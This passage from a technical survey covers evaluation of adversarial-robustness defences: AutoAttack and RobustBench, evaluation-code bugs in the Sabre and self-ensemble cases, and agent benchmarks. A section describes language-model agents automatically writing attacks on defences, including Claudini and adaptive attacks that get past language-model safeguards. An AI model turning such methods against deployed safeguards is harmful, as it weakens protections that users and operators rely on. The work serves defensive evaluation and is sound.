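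The result also depends on how the evaluator plants the example. Suppose the attack mistakenly applies ε to normalised images and so uses only a quarter of the budget. If the evaluator plants the example at the full distance, measured in ordinary pixel values, the attack can't reach it and fails the test. If the evaluator also measures that distance on the normalised scale, the attack can reach the example and may pass.

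## AutoAttack and RobustBench: retesting published defences with one fixed suite

Indicators and planted examples can show that an attack has failed, but someone still has to build a better one. Until 2020, a few specialists did this by hand for other people's defences. Then Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a suite that runs with the same settings on every model. They retested more than 50 published models with it, and nearly all were less robust than their designers had reported.

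### Re-evaluation by hand

Of the nine ICLR 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, seven masked their gradients. They traced the masking to three causes, each with its own remedy:

- Shattered gradients come from rounding errors or from a component with no useful derivative, such as thermometer encoding. BPDA replaces the missing gradient.
- Stochastic gradients come from random choices inside the defence. EoT averages over them.
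- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that run a network many times in a loop, for example to find a cleaner version of the image. The attacker can search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, and so avoid computing a gradient through it.

Six of the seven defences then kept between 0% and 9% accuracy. The seventh, tested on MNIST, kept 55%. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, and the one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47%, consistent with its designers' claims.

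Only about a third of the defences published in 2018 came with an adaptive evaluation. By 2020 nearly all of them did, but this helped less than one might expect. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, describes spending two months with Florian Tramèr, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry on breaking thirteen more. Tramèr and colleagues list what they had to do differently from the original evaluations, and most defences needed more than one change:

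| Change to the original evaluation | Defences affected, of 13 |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defence, or something very close to it | 7 |
| Concentrate on the one or two components that matter | 6 |
| Choose an objective that is easier to optimise | 6 |
| Replace a loss that doesn't track whether the attack succeeds | 5 |
| Use another search method, more steps or more restarts | 5 |
| Use a stronger attack during adversarial training | 3 |

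A loss that doesn't track attack success is a deeper problem than one that is hard to optimise, because the model may still correctly classify the image that maximises the loss. The last row covers defences that combine adversarial training with another idea. Several were less robust than adversarial training alone because the attack used in training was too weak.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for these attacks. They insist that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, but some of the changes in the table look possible to automate. Croce and Hein automated two of them, the better search and the more suitable loss.

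### How Auto-PGD chooses its step size

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame three features of ordinary PGD for many bad evaluations. Its step size is fixed, it takes no account of how many steps it has left, and it carries on in the same way whether or not the loss is rising. Auto-PGD (APGD) corrects all three. With 100 steps, it works as follows:

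1. Start with a step size of 2ε, which is enough to cross the whole budget in one move.
2. At each step, compute the point $u^{t+1}$ to which ordinary PGD would move. Then combine that move with the previous one, so that the search doesn't change direction too abruptly:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + 0.75\,(u^{t+1}-x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t-x^{t-1})\Big).$$

3. Pause at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 to check progress.
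4. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the last check left the step size alone and the highest loss found hasn't improved since.
5. After halving, return to the point with the highest loss so far and continue from there.

A search that alternates between two points raises the loss on only half of its steps, so the next check would halve its step size. The attack explores the whole perturbation budget during the long first stretch, then refines the best point it has found during the later ones. The spacing of the checks scales with the length of the run, so the user only has to choose the number of steps.

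Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the models where it did worse had masked gradients, and on these PGD did best with an extreme, constant step size of 2ε. But APGD's average gain was small. It reduced robust accuracy to 54.0%, compared with 54.8% for the best overall version of PGD.

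### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

Changing the loss made a bigger difference. Cross-entropy loses its gradient when the gaps between a model's class scores are very large, so Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) instead:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The loss is positive only if the model is wrong, and it lies between −1 and 0 if the model is right.

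Suppose a model gives three classes scores of 10, 7 and 4, and the first class is correct. The DLR loss is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −300/600, which is still −0.5, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss either. But the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero after the multiplication.

Carlini and Wagner's loss, which uses only the numerator, avoids most of this problem but still changes with the scale of the scores. On individual models it did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Averaged over the 43 models, robust accuracy under APGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with DLR. Changing the loss therefore made several times as much difference as the new step-size rule.

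AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR, which pushes the image towards one particular wrong class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}.$$

The attack targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. For one CIFAR-10 model, targeting each class separately reduced robust accuracy from 48.4% to 35.9%. The formula needs at least four classes, so this version doesn't work on a two-class model such as a malware detector.

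### Four attacks in sequence

AutoAttack runs four attacks, each on the images that have survived the ones before it:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps per target class.
- A targeted version of FAB, the minimum-norm attack that jumps to the nearest estimated decision boundary, also for 100 steps per class. The original FAB compares the boundaries of all the classes at every step, which takes too much time and memory on ImageNet.
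- Square Attack, with 5,000 forward passes.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed the last of these to work without gradients. It changes a square patch at a random position in the image, keeps the change if the model's scores move towards a misclassification, and tries another patch. The changes always use nearly the whole perturbation budget. Because the attack uses only the scores, masked gradients don't affect it. On ImageNet it needed between a third and about half as many queries as the best earlier score-based L∞ attack.

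An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Foolbox's developers recommended this rule in 2017, but they left the choice of attacks to the user. AutoAttack fixes the attacks and their settings, so two people who test the same model should get nearly the same robust accuracy. This requires each library's copy of the attacks to match the original, and in practice APGD gives different results in different libraries.

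### The published figures after retesting

Croce and Hein tested 49 models that make no random choices, most of them from papers at leading conferences. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. These are six of the models, with the robust accuracy that each attack left on its own:

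| Model | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
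| Xiao and colleagues (k-WTA), CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Taghanaki and colleagues, MNIST | 64.3% | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On Pang and colleagues' model, APGD failed almost completely with the cross-entropy loss but succeeded on every image with the DLR loss. On Atzmon and colleagues' model, it again failed almost completely with cross-entropy, while the DLR version reduced accuracy to 41.2%. That model's cross-entropy gradients were almost all zero, and dividing its scores by a constant made ordinary PGD work much better. FAB found no adversarial examples for k-WTA, where Square Attack did best. Across all 49 models, the DLR version of APGD was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on at least one model.

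The retest also changed the ranking. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at an L∞ budget of 8/255, the top two had reported robust accuracies of 68.7% and 66.9%. Under AutoAttack they fell to 36.5% and 26.9%, which put them 17th and 22nd. Anyone who had built on them would have chosen weaker defences than Mądry and colleagues' older network, which had a robust accuracy of 44.0%.

Small differences deserve less weight because some designers had measured accuracy on only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein trained a new model with the published code when they couldn't get the original. Either could explain a gap of one point, but almost certainly not a gap of 30. AutoAttack failed to lower the reported figure for only one model, which had a reported accuracy of 52.81% and kept 52.84% under AutoAttack. Its designers had run PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, so a well-run ordinary attack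 can still match the suite, but with much more computation.

Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised models, using a modified suite. APGD averaged 20 gradients at each step, Square Attack averaged 20 forward passes, and FAB was usually left out because its images lie so close to the decision boundary that a new random draw can make them fail. Accuracy fell below the reported figure in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven. In one test it fell from 47.6% to 9.9%.

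### RobustBench's rules

A retest goes out of date as people publish new defences. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a permanent leaderboard around AutoAttack. The leaderboard covers L∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and L2 budgets of 0.5 on the two CIFAR datasets. Separate lists report accuracy on images with ordinary damage, such as blur or noise, that is not chosen to fool the model.

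Anyone who submits a defence to RobustBench must have a public paper about it and share the trained model with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The organisers can temporarily list a model with the AutoAttack result its designers reported, but they mark it as unverified and may remove it if they never receive the model. RobustBench tests each model against the threat model used in its training, whereas DeepSec tested defences at budgets and norms that their designers had never claimed they could resist.

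The organisers also exclude three types of model:

- Models whose gradients are zero for most inputs. These need BPDA or a similar attack that someone has to adapt to the defence.
- Models that make random choices. EoT isn't always enough against them, and their answers can change between runs, so "robust accuracy" no longer has quite the same meaning.
- Models that run an optimisation loop each time they classify an image. Computing a gradient through the loop is very difficult or very expensive.

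These rules would have excluded thermometer encoding and the random resizing defence from ICLR 2018. Croce and colleagues argue that defences of these types usually make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They admit that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, but they prefer reliable figures to covering every kind of defence with some figures far too high. That seems sensible for a ranking, but it means that a defence's absence from RobustBench is not evidence against it.

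The organisers collect many of the models in a "model zoo", and users can load a network from it with two lines of PyTorch code. Before the model zoo, people usually tested new attacks on two well-known defences. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points, about three images in 10,000, so it was hard to tell from that network which attack was better.

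In 2021, the top CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 kept 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. It and the runner-up were both versions of PGD adversarial training with extra data. The ImageNet list then had only six L∞ models, and the one ImageNet model that Croce and Hein had tested at 4/255 kept 27.6%. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness. It also notes that the leaderboard contains no undefended models, so readers can't see how much a defence lowers normal accuracy. Newer defences lower it less than early ones did, but the loss is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

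### When Square Attack beats the gradient attacks

The k-WTA result in the table should worry an evaluator, because gradient attacks ought to do at least as well as Square Attack, yet Square Attack lowered the accuracy left by the other three attacks by more than 10 points. When Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. AutoAttack had shown that the reported 52.4% was wrong, but its own figure was still more than double the accuracy found with 30 restarts.

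After this, AutoAttack began warning users whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 images on the CIFAR-10 test set) beyond what the gradient attacks achieve. RobustBench marks such a model's entry as potentially unreliable, and its organisers run further attacks on it. When they published the paper, k-WTA was the only entry with this mark. Other checks warn the user if a model breaks one of the leaderboard's three restrictions.

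The warning can't detect masking in a defence that stops all four attacks, and it may give false alarms on some data. Square Attack was the best single attack on nearly all the MNIST models in the retest, including several with no known masking, by margins of around one to five points. Researchers had also started to treat five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues, including this one, as a complete test for masked gradients, although Athalye and colleagues had written that the signs might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of the five signs and still owe its apparent robustness to masking, particularly if it adds random noise to the network.

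### What a fixed suite can miss

AutoAttack's robustness estimates are very accurate for the models at the top of the leaderboard. RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found with any attack, which for the leading model of 2021 was 66.56%, against 66.58% under AutoAttack. The difference came from a further attack by the model's designers, which fooled it on only two more images in 10,000. Adversarial training produces networks with usable gradients, and AutoAttack's four attacks seem to find nearly all the adversarial examples on them that other known attacks find.

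The agreement is worse on defences that work in some other way. On k-WTA, a simple adaptive attack more than halved the robust accuracy. AutoAttack can also run without an error on a defence whose code breaks the gradients, and then report a robust accuracy that is far too high. Talluri, an independent researcher, reviews two further problems in *AUTO-ART* (2026), relying on other people's experiments for both. Defences that clean each image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, looked robust until researchers computed their gradients correctly and sampled their random choices often enough. A later attack, designed for models in which one part of the loss far outweighs another, did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

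Designers can also end up fitting their defences to a published test without cheating. Suppose a group tries 50 versions of a defence and submits the one that scores best under AutoAttack. That version may be more robust than the others, or it may just happen to resist AutoAttack's four attacks, and the group can't tell which from the score alone.

Croce and colleagues accept most of this. Croce and Hein had proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences, and RobustBench combines it with outside attacks. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the result goes into the second column. Croce and colleagues say that an earlier site, RobustML, stopped giving a good picture of the field because it ran no standard attack and too few volunteers tested the defences. RobustBench's second column also depends on volunteers, so matching columns may mean that a model resisted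 several experts or that no expert tried to attack it.

The leaderboard's figures are also specific to one norm. Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with several kinds of change and found a 23.5-point gap between their average and worst-case robustness. This is a good reason not to read the L∞ figures as general robustness, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### Automating the adaptive part

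Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Yao, Bielik and colleagues disagreed in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They observed that experts build most adaptive attacks from the same reusable parts, and wrote a program that searches through combinations of those parts for each defence. The program is more flexible than AutoAttack, but it can only use parts that somebody has already written, and a new defence may need a new part.

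A language model can write the missing part. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how well language-model agents do this. An agent here is a model that can read files, write and run code, and use the results to decide what to do next. The agent receives a defence's code, a working example of how to classify an image with it, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of those images that stay within the budget and fool the defence. Grading is unusually easy for a research task because it takes only one run of the defended classifier.

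To find defences, Carlini and colleagues filtered more than 600,000 papers down to 211 clearly distinct defences with public code. After a few hours of work on each, they could run the code from only 46 papers, about 22%. The rest usually failed because of outdated libraries or missing instructions. The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, since some papers describe several defences and other people had rewritten some of them. They added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, which contain real defences rewritten to be short and easy to follow.

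General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then wrote an agent that works through the steps a human expert would take: get the defence to classify images, make it possible to compute gradients, check the gradients with FGSM, and move on to a many-step attack. This is how many of the 51 real implementations three models got through each stage:

| Stage | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
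|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies images correctly | 12 | 15 | 31 |
| Gives usable gradients | 9 | 12 | 22 |
| FGSM works | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| Many-step attack works | 5 | 6 | 11 |

The best of these agents broke 21% of the real defences, and it failed on more of them at the first stage than at any other. Its failures were mostly in programming. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, because the models kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. The remaining failures were closer to the ones human evaluators make. When a defence masked its gradients, the agents could take steps along the gradient but never worked out why the steps didn't work. One agent substituted an invented, unrelated gradient for a component that had no derivative. Giving the agents the paper about the defence didn't help, and sometimes made them do worse.

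Success on the exercises did not reliably predict success on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer exercises (54%) but more real defences (21%). Attacking a defence cost about $0.50 to $4, depending on the model, whereas the thirteen re-evaluations of 2020 took four experts two months.

The benchmark counts a defence as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half of its normal accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classifies 87.1% of normal images correctly and 44.0% under AutoAttack, which is just over half, so AutoAttack doesn't break it by this standard. The highest possible score is therefore probably below 100%, and an agent shouldn't lose credit for failing to break a defence that works. Breaking a defence doesn't always refute the original paper, because Carlini and colleagues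 sometimes used simplified versions of a defence or settings that may not have been the best.

The scores rose quickly. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), published that July, Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences. An ensemble of several agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. These are still the latest published scores on the benchmark, but they come from models that are now old. Agents have since become much better at working with unfamiliar code, which was the main obstacle in the early runs, so a current agent could probably break well over 37% of the real defences.

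The newest work of this kind, *Claudini* (2026), attacks language models instead of image classifiers. Its agents start with a collection of existing attacks and their results, write a new attack, test it within a fixed amount of computation, and repeat the process without human help. The resulting attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods, including versions with automatically tuned settings. The paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for evaluating a defence, the role that Croce and Hein proposed for AutoAttack six years earlier. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past language-model defences with adaptive attacks, showing that a fixed list of attacks is not enough to test them.

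An agent's failure to break a defence is harder to interpret than a failed run of AutoAttack. AutoAttack runs the same steps every time, so years of results show where it works well and where it doesn't. An agent may try quite different attacks on the same defence from one run to the next. If a paper reports only the final accuracy, readers can't tell whether the agent tried a serious attack or spent its time on installation errors.

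## Sabre and the self-ensemble defence: errors in the code around a correct attack

AutoAttack fixes the attack and its settings, but evaluators still write the code that connects an attack to a defence, and an error in that code can make the result wrong. Two evaluations from 2024 had such errors, although the PGD code in both was correct. In the evaluation of Sabre, a defence that filters images, the surrounding code gave PGD a bad gradient, so a defence that didn't work looked very strong. In an attack on the multi-resolution self-ensemble, another defence, the surrounding code let PGD exceed its budget by up to 20 times, which made the defence look weaker than it was.

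### Impossible figures in the Sabre paper

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) presented a defence that filters each image by frequency and reconstructs it before classification. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had published DeepSec five years earlier. Diallo and Patras claimed that Sabre cut the success rate of attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at an L∞ budget of 8/255. For comparison, RobustBench's leading model of 2021 misclassified about a third of the test images at that budget.

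In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) argues that Sabre's published results already showed that the attack had failed. The clearest sign was Sabre's accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey and no model can score above about 10% on ten equally common classes. The paper gives this accuracy as 92.66%, which GPT-4 estimated from a screenshot and Carlini then checked. His blog post on the case, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, instead gives "over 60%" on MNIST. The two figures don't match, but both are far above the 10% limit.

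In one result, Sabre also seemed to do better under attack, with 83% accuracy on normal images and 94% on attacked ones. Diallo and Patras attributed this to the defence removing noise from its inputs. But an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, which would have kept accuracy at 83%, so the attack they used was weaker than leaving the images alone.

According to Carlini, a defence paper at the same conference a year earlier had even stranger results. It reported that attacks allowed to change each pixel by up to 2.5 succeeded only about 30% of the time, although pixels run from 0 to 1, so a change of 1.0 is enough to turn any image into any other. It also claimed that its defence resists an attacker who can overwrite the central 90% of an MNIST image, which contains nearly all of the digit. Reviewers could have spotted the errors in both papers without running any code.

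### The wrapper that hid a good gradient

Diallo and Patras had used BPDA, which substitutes an approximate gradient for a component that has no useful one. But PyTorch could already differentiate Sabre's filter, so the wrapper threw away a correct gradient and replaced it with a worse one. Leaving out the details of the filter, Carlini's correction looks like this:

```python
self.transform = BPDAWrapper(transform)   # original code
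self.transform = transform                # corrected code
```

With this one line changed, the original evaluation code reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

An invented example with two pixels shows how much damage such a wrapper can do. Suppose a filter replaces both pixels with their average, $m = (x_1 + x_2)/2$, and the classifier multiplies the first filtered value by 3 and subtracts the second. Its score is then

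$$s = 3m - m = 2m = x_1 + x_2.$$

The true gradient is (1, 1), so darkening both pixels by ε lowers the score by 2ε. BPDA with the identity function treats the filter as if it did nothing and returns the classifier's own weights, (3, −1), as the gradient. To lower the score, PGD therefore darkens the first pixel and brightens the second by the same amount. The average stays the same, and so does the score, however many steps PGD takes. Sabre's filter is more complicated, and the substituted gradient may have kept some useful information, but the cause of the failure is the same.

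This kind of masking is easy to overlook because the gradient isn't zero and the attack visibly changes the image. Pintor and colleagues' check for unavailable gradients tests for zeros and errors, so it probably wouldn't have fired. Their final check, an attack with no limit on the size of the change, probably would have. Seeing BPDA in an evaluation can also reassure readers, because it suggests that somebody adapted the attack to the defence. ART users can make the same mistake without writing a wrapper, because ART uses the identity approximation by default for filters that aren't written in the model's framework.

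The safest approach is to run the attack both with and without BPDA, if the code allows it, and count an image as robust only if both versions fail. This doubles the computation but avoids guessing which gradient is better.

### Three more versions of Sabre

When Carlini reported the error, Diallo and Patras replied that their first code release had been incomplete. They released new code with an added component, not described in their paper, that rounds pixel values. The amount of rounding depends on ε, which the defence takes as a setting. If ε is above 0.08, the code rounds each pixel to a whole number, which makes it either black or white. Otherwise, it rounds to one decimal place.

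On MNIST, rounding is a powerful defence by itself. At the usual budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 or lower a white one from 1 to 0.7, and rounding undoes both changes. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are nearly black or nearly white, so the attacker can change the rounded values of only the few in between.

On CIFAR-10, rounding to one decimal place can help the attacker. A pixel of 0.54 rounds to 0.5, but if the attacker raises it by 8/255 to 0.571, it rounds to 0.6, so a change of about 0.03 becomes a change of 0.1. If pixel values were spread evenly, about 63% of them would be close enough to a rounding threshold for this to work. Diallo and Patras later said that the fix needed further adjustment for CIFAR-10, and this effect may be part of the reason.

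Rounding also masks gradients, because its output is flat between the jumps. The code calls its rounding function `diff_round`, which suggests a smooth version that PyTorch can differentiate, but a smooth function that closely follows real rounding is also nearly flat over most of its range. Carlini again changed one line, adding BPDA around the rounding step. The identity function is a good approximation here because rounding to one decimal place never moves a pixel by more than 0.05. Carlini's paper reports that the change brought robust accuracy to "below baseline levels".

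By Carlini's account, Diallo and Patras then said they had another fix, but for six weeks they didn't provide the code or describe the fix. He wrote to them six times and asked the conference's programme chairs for help, then published his criticism on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference. The new code arrived on 27 May and changed about 300 lines, and the paper again didn't describe the changes. Carlini broke it by disabling one line during the attack, which took robust accuracy back to 0%.

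Carlini broke all four versions of the code that his paper covers, but he doesn't explain what masked the gradients in the fourth. He revised the paper on 27 May and again on 1 July.

Diallo and Patras said they had left the added components out of the paper for lack of space, and that the components weren't fundamental to their method. Carlini objects that if the defence is secure only with these components, they are essential and the paper should have described them. Otherwise the defence should have worked without them, but its accuracy under attack was 0%. His argument seems sound. The published experiments may have used a more complete version than the first public code, but then the paper reported figures for a defence it hadn't fully described, and nobody could have reproduced them from the text.

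### How the self-ensemble works

The second case began with an unusual defence that seemed to need no adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, took part of their inspiration from the human eye, which makes small jumps and so sees an object in many slightly different ways. Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop that year. On a CIFAR image, the defence works as follows:

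1. Make copies of the image at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and scale them all back up to 32.
2. Alter each copy at random, with noise of strength 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1, a shift of up to three pixels, and small changes to contrast and colour.
3. Stack the four copies into a single input with 12 colour channels instead of 3, and pass it to one network.
4. Take a separate class prediction from several layers of the network and combine them.

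The last step relies on an observation about how attacks work. If an attack makes the network's final layer mistake a dog for a car, the features in earlier layers still mostly look like those of a dog. An ordinary average of the layers' scores wouldn't make good use of this, because one badly fooled layer with a very high score could outweigh all the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead use a method they call CrossMax. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers. The class's final score is its k-th highest value, where k is a setting. Here is an invented example with three layers and k = 2:

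| | Dog | Car | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer B | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Layer C (fooled) | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| Average | 3.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The average gives "car" and CrossMax gives "dog".

CrossMax also makes the gradient hard to follow. In the example, the final score for "car" comes from layer B alone, so PGD gets no information about how to change the other two layers. A small step can change which layer supplies the score, and therefore the gradient. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this "cat-and-mouse-like" behaviour as an obstacle for attackers. The random noise, about three times as strong as the usual budget of 8/255, is a second obstacle.

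A large network with this defence kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. It matched the top three models on CIFAR-10 and beat the best on CIFAR-100 by about 5 points. Light adversarial training raised its accuracy to about 78% and 51%. But the defence makes random choices, which RobustBench's rules exclude, so these results needed to be confirmed with an adaptive attack.

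### A budget that grew every round

Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Florian Tramèr published such an attack in November 2024, in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They concluded that the randomness and the ensembling had masked the gradients, and reported that the defence's accuracy fell to 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Carlini and Tramèr have probably broken more defences than anyone else.

The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds, refining the images each time. The outer loop was roughly equivalent to this:

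```python
x_adv = x
for r in range(20):
    x_adv = pgd(model, x_adv, y, eps=8/255)
```

The `pgd` function correctly projects each image back to within 8/255 of the image it receives. In the first round, that is the original. From the second round on, it is an image that the attack has already changed, so the attack gets a fresh budget each time. After $n$ rounds, the change can be as large as

$$n \times \frac{8}{255},$$

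which comes to 160/255 after 20 rounds. The table follows an imaginary pixel with an original brightness of 60 on the scale from 0 to 255. The last column gives the largest change to any pixel that Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, measured when he ran the code.

| Round | Brightness before | Brightness after | Change from original | Largest change measured |
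|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 68 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 68 | 76 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 76 | 84 | 24 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 84 | 92 | 32 | 30.5 |
| 20 | 212 | 220 | 160 | up to 160 |

The measured changes are slightly smaller than the maximum, presumably because no pixel moved by the full 8 in the same direction every time.

By the sixteenth round, the change could reach 128/255, just over half the pixel range. At that size, any defence's accuracy should be no better than chance, which is 1% on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. The original figures of 4% and 1% are therefore almost useless for judging robustness at 8/255.

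Fort found the error by writing his own version of the attack, which tracked the size of the change. His results didn't match the published ones, so he read Zhang and colleagues' code. Jie Zhang confirmed the problem by email on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later.

### Measuring the final distance

The correction is to give PGD both the original image, which sets the budget, and the current image, which is only the starting point:

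```python
x_adv = x
for r in range(20):
    x_adv = pgd(model, x, y, eps=8/255, start=x_adv)

assert (x_adv - x).abs().max() <= 8/255 + 1e-6
```

The last line would have caught the error. It measures the largest change to any pixel and stops the program if that change exceeds the budget. The extra 0.000001 allows for rounding error.

Most of the usual sanity checks can't detect an attack that exceeds its budget, because they are designed to catch attacks that are too weak. Such an attack beats single-step attacks, succeeds when the budget is unlimited, and would easily find a planted adversarial example. None of Pintor and colleagues' indicators would detect it either. The strong result also looks like success to an evaluator trying to break a defence, who then has less reason to look for a bug.

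A library's checks may not catch an error in the user's loop. Foolbox's success table includes only adversarial examples within the budget, but Foolbox measures their distance from the images it receives. If the user passes in the previous round's output as if it were the original, every round looks valid. A check inside the loop has the same problem if it compares each image with that round's starting point.

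Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial images and checking them with a separate script. The script should load the originals directly from the dataset rather than from a variable that the attack may have overwritten. It can also run the complete defence on the saved images to confirm the accuracy.

An evaluation should check the perturbation budget at the end of the attack, because a valid attack may exceed it in intermediate steps. Zhang and colleagues' corrected attack uses Auto-PGD with an initial budget of 3ε, or 24/255, and reduces it to ε before finishing. A check after every step would reject this attack even though its final images are within the budget.

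### The corrected figures

With the error fixed, Zhang and colleagues measured 10.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. Fort ran his own bounded attack on a stronger model, which combined predictions from 54 layers of the large ResNet152 network. Zhang and colleagues had attacked a smaller version from a public demonstration.

| Evaluation at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
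| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, AutoAttack | about 72% | about 48% |
| Zhang and colleagues, budget exceeded | 4% | 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, corrected | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Fort, stronger model, preliminary | not reported | over 20% |

Zhang and colleagues' main conclusion still holds after the correction. A well-designed attack leaves far less accuracy than AutoAttack did, so most of the apparent robustness came from masked gradients. On CIFAR-10, the corrected accuracy is about a quarter of the 44.0% that Mądry and colleagues' much older network retains under AutoAttack. But Fort is right that the defence isn't completely broken, since PGD usually reduces an undefended network's accuracy to about 0% at this budget.

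The two sides' corrected figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different models. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images, which gives a margin of error of 6 or 7 percentage points. The difference between their results on the two datasets may therefore be due to chance. Fort's figure is less certain, since he calls it preliminary and gives only a lower limit for the accuracy he measured. Both measured accuracies are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower either one.

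Fort showed two images from his bounded attacks to an audience at EPFL, a Swiss university, and had them choose from a short list of classes. Most people took a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the model had. Fort concludes that if a change of 8/255 can alter what people see, the image no longer has a clear right answer, and it seems unfair to count the model's answer as an error. This could matter for tiny, blurry images like those in CIFAR-100, but two selected images and a limited choice of answers can't show how often it happens. A test with many randomly chosen images, including unaltered ones for comparison, would be needed to tell how much of the measured loss in accuracy it explains.

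## AttackBench: 102 attack implementations under one budget

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) found that the same attack could rank near the top in one library's version and near the bottom in another's, although evaluators usually assume that the versions work about equally well. It tested 20 attacks from six libraries on nine models, with the same limit on computation, and scored the attacks instead of the models. An earlier comparison by the torchattacks developers had already given some reason to doubt that assumption, but it covered only three libraries and 50 images.

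### The same conditions for every attack

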